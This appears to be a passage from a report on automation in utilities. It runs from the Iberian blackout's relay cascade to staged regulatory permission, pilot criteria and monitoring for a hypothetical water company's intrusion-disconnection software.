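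At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts near Badajoz disconnected 19 seconds later, followed by 928 megawatts across several provinces, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. The last connection to France failed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

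#### Whether the disconnections were wrong

Some plants disconnected when they should have stayed connected. A significant number did so before the voltage reached the required threshold, and some had protection settings below the regulatory limits, pv magazine reported. Others disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief voltage rise pass.

Even correct relay settings would have left little margin. Spanish rules allowed the main network to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A relay set within the rules could therefore disconnect its plant at almost the same voltage that the network was allowed to reach.

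Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, described some of the disconnections as incorrect and asked for a review of overvoltage settings. It had an interest in this explanation, since controlling the voltage was part of its job. The expert panel agreed about the settings but found many other causes, including conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than required. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

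#### Where automation was missing

Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have lowered the voltage, but staff switched them by hand. Staff had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to switch in the rest. The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically.

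Renewable plants could have helped too. According to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, Spain had for many years required them to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the grid operator had identified the problem and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules. Waiting for approval can therefore leave a network exposed, although nobody can be sure the new rules would have prevented this blackout.

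Emergency automation worked as designed. It disconnects some customers to restore the balance when the network's frequency falls, a sign that demand exceeds supply. But the main threat that day was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further because it lightens the load on the lines. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

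### How correct local actions add up

A relay protects one piece of equipment using measurements taken nearby. Disconnecting a plant protects that plant but leaves the remaining equipment to absorb the change. If it can, the disturbance stops there. Otherwise the next relay operates, also correctly by its own settings, and makes conditions even worse.

A simplified network shows how sharp the boundary can be. Suppose that ten plants disconnect at 436, 437 and so on up to 445 kilovolts, and that a disturbance raises the voltage to 436, disconnecting the first plant. If its loss raises the voltage by 0.5 kilovolts, the voltage settles at 436.5 and the other nine stay connected. If each loss raises the voltage by 1.5 kilovolts, the second plant disconnects at 437.5, the voltage rises to 439, two more disconnect, and soon all ten have disconnected. The relays are identical in both cases, and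 testing any one of them would find no fault.

Identical settings make disconnections worse. If ten plants are all set to disconnect at 436 kilovolts, they disconnect together, however little each one affects the voltage. Thousands of small devices from the same manufacturer can behave like one large power station that nobody monitors. Data from makers of solar equipment showed that rooftop panels in Spain disconnected as the voltage rose. Small generators disconnected in a similar way during the British power cut of 2019.

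Electricity users can cause the same problem. A data centre may switch to its own backup supply when the voltage dips, which protects its computers but suddenly removes a large load from the network. In 2025 data centres twice cut demand by more than 1,000 megawatts, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), and many smaller cuts exceeded 100 megawatts. NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) describes plans for a May 2026 alert telling companies how to handle the modelling, protection and control of such loads. NERC also wants to bring certain large computing sites under mandatory standards.

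Owners have little reason to solve this themselves, because a plant that stays connected a few seconds longer risks damage to its own equipment, while the benefit goes to everyone on the network. Someone with a view of the whole system has to coordinate the settings, for instance by requiring different delays, and check that owners have applied them. The panel also wants grid operators to investigate unexpected disconnections in normal operation, since a plant that disconnects too readily then is likely to do so in a crisis.

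### When a small step helps

Feeder switching succeeds because delay causes most of the harm, the action stays local, and another line has capacity to spare. Opening two switches and closing a third affects two feeders, so even a bad mistake in the earlier example would cut power to about 4,000 customers. Quick action mattered in Ohio and Spain too, but each disconnection there shifted the burden to equipment with little spare capacity. Faster relays would have spread the failure sooner, although faster reactors would have helped in Spain by adding the missing capacity.

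These conditions can change within a day. A neighbouring feeder with plenty of spare capacity on a mild night may have none on a hot afternoon. The software's authority should therefore depend on current conditions, and the software should leave the decision to staff when it cannot confirm spare capacity.

Cutting a pumping station's remote connection has some of the same advantages. It affects only one station, an intruder may do more damage the longer the connection stays open, and the local controller and stored water provide the spare capacity. The evidence from feeder switching only partly applies, because a short circuit produces an unmistakable surge of current, while an intruder tries to look like an engineer. Faults are also frequent enough that five projects collected 266 operations in a year, and it is easy to see when customers get their power back. Serious attacks are rare, and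 it is hard to see when one has been prevented.

Here too, actions that are each correct can together cause a problem. One station on local control can refill its tank without affecting anyone, but if 200 stations switch in the same minute, their pumps may all start together and draw on the same water mains, lowering the pressure for customers whose own station is working normally. Testing the stations one by one would not reveal this. The company would need to simulate the whole water network, and it could give the local controllers different starting delays so that the pumps do not all run at once.

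## From pilot to general use

The water company's software may never reach its other 190 stations, even if the pilot at the first ten succeeds. This could happen even if no home loses its supply, the crews trust the equipment, and the manager in charge recommends the software for the remaining stations. Research on Dutch water projects suggests that some of the arrangements that help a pilot succeed also make its results hard to use elsewhere.

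### The pilot paradox

*Beyond Experiments* (Van Buuren et al., 2018) compared six Dutch pilots that tested ways of adapting to climate change. Such pilots usually run at the edge of the responsible public bodies or outside them, which gives organisers room to experiment. But this distance left the parent organisations poorly prepared to receive the results, which often did not fit existing policy. Van Buuren and colleagues called this the "pilot paradox".

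*Pilots en hun doorwerking* (van Popering-Verkerk, Vreugdenhil and colleagues, 2020), a later report that van Buuren co-wrote, separates a pilot's internal success from its external success. A pilot succeeds internally if it goes as planned, solves its problem or produces new knowledge. It succeeds externally if it leads to further projects or changes in policy. The report lists five conditions that pull in opposite directions, shown here with examples from the water company:

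| Condition | What helps the pilot | What helps its results spread | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Distance from the parent body | A place in its normal work | A project team answers the alarms instead of the night control room |
| Participants | A group of pioneers | Everyone whom the change will affect | Only crews who volunteered take part |
| Policy | Freedom from existing rules | A fit with existing rules and aims | The regulator waives a reporting rule for ten stations |
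| Scope | A small, clearly bounded problem | Enough complexity to represent the whole problem | No pilot station has an old controller |
| Resources | Money and staff set aside | Ordinary budgets | The company hires extra crews for the pilot |

Special resources, such as the extra crews, can distort a pilot's result. With ten crews on standby for ten stations, a crew could reach each station before its tank emptied. If no home lost water, that might be due as much to the crews as to the software. Covering the whole network this way would take 200 crews, and the company normally has five.

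Six cases from one country can show how the paradox arises but not how common it is. Other Dutch work suggests that expansion is difficult. *Conditions for upscaling climate adaptation measures* (2025), a thesis on a project that did expand, notes that few Dutch freshwater pilots have done so. *The Pilot Paradox in Practice*, a master's thesis on projects around the Eems-Dollard estuary, identified rigid regulations, fragmented land ownership and short-term funding as obstacles. A pilot may also lead nowhere because the idea was not good enough. This is a useful result, and it has to remain possible when the service is essential.

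In Dordrecht, the organisers of a group of climate pilots tried to avoid the paradox by considering from the start how to put the results into practice, according to Klimaatadaptatie Nederland, a Dutch website on climate adaptation. Van Popering-Verkerk and colleagues attended the meetings and held seven interviews. Even so, the organisers passed over several promising projects, mainly because they expected too little freedom to shape them, and dropped a business park because it was politically sensitive. These reasons are understandable but favour places where change is easiest. The researchers also helped guide the pilots they studied, so their account is not an independent evaluation.

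### What to agree before the pilot starts

An operator should first decide what the pilot is for. Van Popering-Verkerk and colleagues distinguish between testing an innovation, working out how to implement it, and winning support for it. A pilot meant to win support is a poor test, because its organisers have a reason to choose sites where it will look good. The researchers also warn that people sometimes call a plan a "pilot" when it does not fit normal procedures, since officials agree more readily to something temporary.

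#### Success and stopping criteria

A demand for a perfect record can reject good software. Suppose the company plans to run 50 stations for a year and wants fewer than one false disconnection a week across all 200. If false disconnections happen independently, the software's chance of passing depends on how many the company allows during the trial:

| True rate across 200 stations | Expected number in the trial | Chance of passing if none are allowed | Chance of passing if up to six are allowed |
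|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3 | 5% | 97% |
| One every two weeks | 6.5 | 0.1% | 52% |
| One a week | 13 | Almost zero | 3% |

Allowing six false disconnections protects the company from software that misses the target and usually passes software that is much better than the target. The software in the middle row is good enough but would fail the trial about half the time. A longer trial would make that less likely but would delay the decision.

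Some failures are too serious to count against an allowance. The company should turn off automatic disconnection at once if it ever stops the pumps, or if the software exceeds its action limits.

Two organisations can agree such limits in advance even when their interests differ. Some American data centres are preparing to reduce their electricity use when the grid is short of power. Emerald AI, whose software coordinates these reductions, told the trade publication Utility Dive that the utility sets the maximum size, frequency and duration of reductions, and the minimum notice for them. The data centre sets minimum levels that protect its critical work.

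#### Who decides and who pays

The manager who runs the pilot should be able to stop it but should not decide whether it succeeded, because after months of work that manager will want it to succeed. Someone else at the company should compare the results with the criteria, and the regulator should decide whether the software may be used more widely.

GovernEUR and Deltares, two organisations involved in the Dordrecht research, advise reserving money and staff for both a pilot and what follows it. Costs in the later stages can rise much faster than the number of stations. With five crews, ten stations and four hours of stored water, the company's harm limit was 20,000 home-hours, or £100,000 in compensation at £5 per home-hour. With 50 stations and the same five crews, the last station would wait 30 hours, and the limit would rise to 1.3 million home-hours, or £6.5 million. With all 200 stations,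 it would be 23.2 million home-hours, or £116 million.

The company will therefore need more crews, larger tanks or tighter limits on how many stations can fail together. Before the pilot, it should ask its economic regulator whether it may charge customers for these measures. Otherwise, even if the pilot succeeds, general use could be delayed for years until the next price review.

#### Publishing failures

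If ten water companies each pilot software that has an even chance of passing, about five pilots will succeed. If only those five companies publish their results, an eleventh company will see five successes and no failures. Before a company knows its result, it should therefore promise to publish it. If the pilot fails, the company should say so immediately, but it can withhold details that would help an attacker until it has fixed the weakness.

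### The gap between testing and permission

Respondents to Ofgem's 2026 consultation on its AI technical sandbox asked for clear pathways from testing to real-world use, in line with licences, industry codes and market arrangements. Ofgem maintained that testing does not confer approval or guarantee a place in another scheme. It will help direct results to the right scheme, and participants will have to consider from the start what changes to licences, codes or regulations their system might need.

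Respondents wanted Ofgem to make sure that taking part did not imply endorsement or guaranteed progress. A test on equipment separate from the live network could not justify such a guarantee.

A regulator can promise a decision without promising approval. For example, a water regulator could agree that if a company meets set criteria at ten stations, the regulator will decide within 90 days whether the company may extend its software to 50, and give reasons if it refuses. The regulator could still refuse because of an unforeseen danger. But the company would know which evidence counted and when to expect an answer, and could keep its trained staff together in the meantime.

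### Permission in stages

The regulator can also give permission for a limited number of stations and a limited time. For the water company, the stages might be:

| Stage | Evidence needed to start | Main conditions | Length of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stations | Shadow mode at all 200 stations and tests of local control at the ten | At most two disconnections an hour, for 30 minutes each | Six months |
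| 50 stations | The ten-station criteria met | The new sites include old controllers and places that are hard to reach | One year |
| 200 stations | At most six false disconnections in the year, none of which stopped the pumps | Enough crews for the larger worst case | Two years, then renewal |

If the company expands from ten stations to 50, a year of operation will be about ten times as much as in the original pilot. By the bootstrapping argument, the company would first need to be 86% confident that no fault in the software could stop the pumps. If it cannot justify that confidence, it should add the other 40 stations in smaller groups.

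#### An event that halts expansion

Suppose that in the fifth month at 50 stations, a crew repairing a pump turns off the local controller's automatic mode so that control-room staff can run the pumps remotely, then forgets to turn it back on. That night the software mistakes a contractor's data transfer for an attack and cuts the connection. The control room can no longer run the pumps, and the local controller does not take over. A tank alarm alerts the staff, and a crew restarts the pumps three hours later. The tank still holds enough water for another hour, so no customer notices.

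The criteria allow six false disconnections and this is only one, but the company halts the expansion because it agreed beforehand to do so if a disconnection ever stopped the pumps. The software again requires approval at all 50 stations while the company investigates. Inspectors find three more stations with automatic mode turned off.

The detection software made an ordinary mistake, and further tests of its accuracy would not have revealed the danger. The remedy is to wire the disconnection switch so that it can open only when the local controller is in automatic mode. Since the detection software has not changed, the company can keep its record of false disconnections. It has to collect new evidence about local control, because crews had properly prepared the stations used in the earlier tests. Another 300 planned disconnections without a failure, on stations as the crews normally leave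 them, would again put the chance of a failed takeover below 1%.

Permission granted in stages is also easier to withdraw, as California showed when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits without stopping Waymo. The water regulator could withdraw permission for one type of controller or one version of the software and leave the rest of the network protected.

### Conditions after approval

Respondents to the sandbox consultation supported "continuous assurance", which means monitoring, testing and checking an AI system throughout its life. This would involve at least four duties for the water company.

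The company should report incidents even when no customer loses water. The reports should cover false disconnections, failures of local control, breaches of the action limits, and intrusions that the software missed. For each incident, an investigator needs the original traffic, the software version, the score the software gave and the command it sent.

The company also has to watch for drift, and false disconnections are too rare to reveal it quickly. If their rate rose from 1 to 1.2 a month, the company would need more than five years of records for an even chance of distinguishing the rise from random variation. Scores just below the threshold can reveal drift sooner because they are more common. If about 1,000 events a month normally come close to the threshold, the count would typically vary by about 30 by chance, so a rise to 1,200 would stand out within a month. A fall also needs investigation,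 since the software may be getting worse at recognising attacks. Staff can check by replaying known attacks.

Updates require a new assessment. The company can replay recorded traffic through the new version, then release it to ten stations at a time. With a day's wait after each group, the last ten of the 200 stations would receive the update 19 days after the first ten. For an urgent detection rule, the company might update larger groups and put more crews on standby.

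Finally, the company should keep practising with the fallback. Testing every station once a year means about four planned disconnections a week. At some stations the drill should last several days, so that crews practise running the station on the fallback as well as switching to it.

### What regulators know about utilities' AI

Few regulators could enforce such conditions today, because many do not know where utilities are using AI. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry in September 2026. The commission said the true extent of AI in the state's utilities was unclear. Despite the article's headline, the inquiry began by collecting information and had not yet audited the companies' systems.

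The order requires each utility to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies for them. The commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI. Utilities must report twice a year and state the type of model they use, such as conventional machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, around mid-November.

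Most of the uses that Utility Dive describes give people information and do not operate equipment. They include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images to find trees that threaten power lines. The order defines AI much more broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. Read literally, this could include an old protective relay. A list of every system that fits the definition would be long, and the commission would still need to know which systems can act without approval and what they could interrupt.

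An inventory also does not show why an AI system made a particular decision. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports an expert's view that most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement and does not come from the New York inquiry. If it is right, most utilities could not produce the incident reports that staged permission depends on.

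Poor record-keeping was a problem before AI. In 2020 the American utility Avangrid kept its outage data in three separate systems, much of it in spreadsheets and small databases, according to Latitude Media's *The state of utility AI adoption*. Staff had to compile even basic reliability figures by hand. A company with such records would struggle to establish how its network performed before a pilot, which it needs to know to measure what the pilot changed.

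Meanwhile, some utilities are giving software more independence. Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water company in South Carolina, plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes on their own. It says people will remain accountable, but it declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it will automate. The plan may concern only office work, but outsiders cannot tell, which is a good argument for inventories like New York's.

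In Britain, Ofgem has asked for views in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* on a proposal for good practice guidance on how companies should show that an AI system deserves trust. Its plans for the technical sandbox already include assessing each system's risks, testing it under controlled conditions, monitoring it, and having clear procedures for incidents. Ofgem also wants records that let others trace what a system did. The guidance could give companies a common standard of evidence, but by itself it would not establish how much evidence they need to get permission to let software act on live equipment.

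### Commitment and delay

Pilots can create commitments that are hard to reverse. By the end of a year at 50 stations, the water company will have bought equipment, retrained its staff and perhaps told customers that they are better protected. Managers who approved the spending will be reluctant to call it a mistake. The most serious commitment may be a cut in night staff that nobody recorded as part of the pilot. Without enough people at night to approve disconnections, the company cannot go back to human approval, even if the regulator orders it to. The regulator should therefore require the company to keep enough night staff for this at least until the first renewal.

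The opposite complaint is that utilities never get beyond pilots, or never start them. In *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, advocates of AI for power networks told E&E News that years of rejection by regulators had discouraged utilities from pursuing new tools. One of them, Kim Getgen, founded an organisation that runs a clearinghouse for technology providers. Such advocates know the obstacles well but also have an interest in removing them. A count of rejected projects that later worked elsewhere would be stronger evidence.

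The cost of delay depends on what protects the other stations in the meantime. In the earlier example, stopping one attack a year saved £1 million. If the attack is equally likely at any station and the 190 stations outside the pilot have no other defence, another year of waiting costs about £950,000 on average. If staff can approve disconnections at those stations and prevent 90% of the harm, the same wait costs about £95,000.

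The failure that stops the pumps at all 200 stations costs £116 million. To justify a delay that costs £95,000, the extra year would have to reduce the chance of that failure by about one in 1,200. The reduction would have to be about one in 120 for a delay that costs £950,000, and one in 24 if attacks came 50 times a year and staff could still prevent 90% of the harm. These figures leave out illness and other harm that £5 an hour would not cover, so they understate the case for waiting.

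They also assume that the company will learn something from the extra year. More time at the same ten stations would show it little about old controllers elsewhere or events that affect the whole network at once. It would learn more from planned disconnections at other stations, which it could carry out without giving the software any new authority.

To guard against lock-in, permission should expire unless the regulator renews it. When it expires, the software should go back to advising staff, so that a late decision does not leave the stations undefended. Anyone who wants to extend a pilot should have to name the question that the extra time will answer and the result that would change the decision, so that piloting does not continue endlessly. If they cannot, the company should either expand the software's use or stop.
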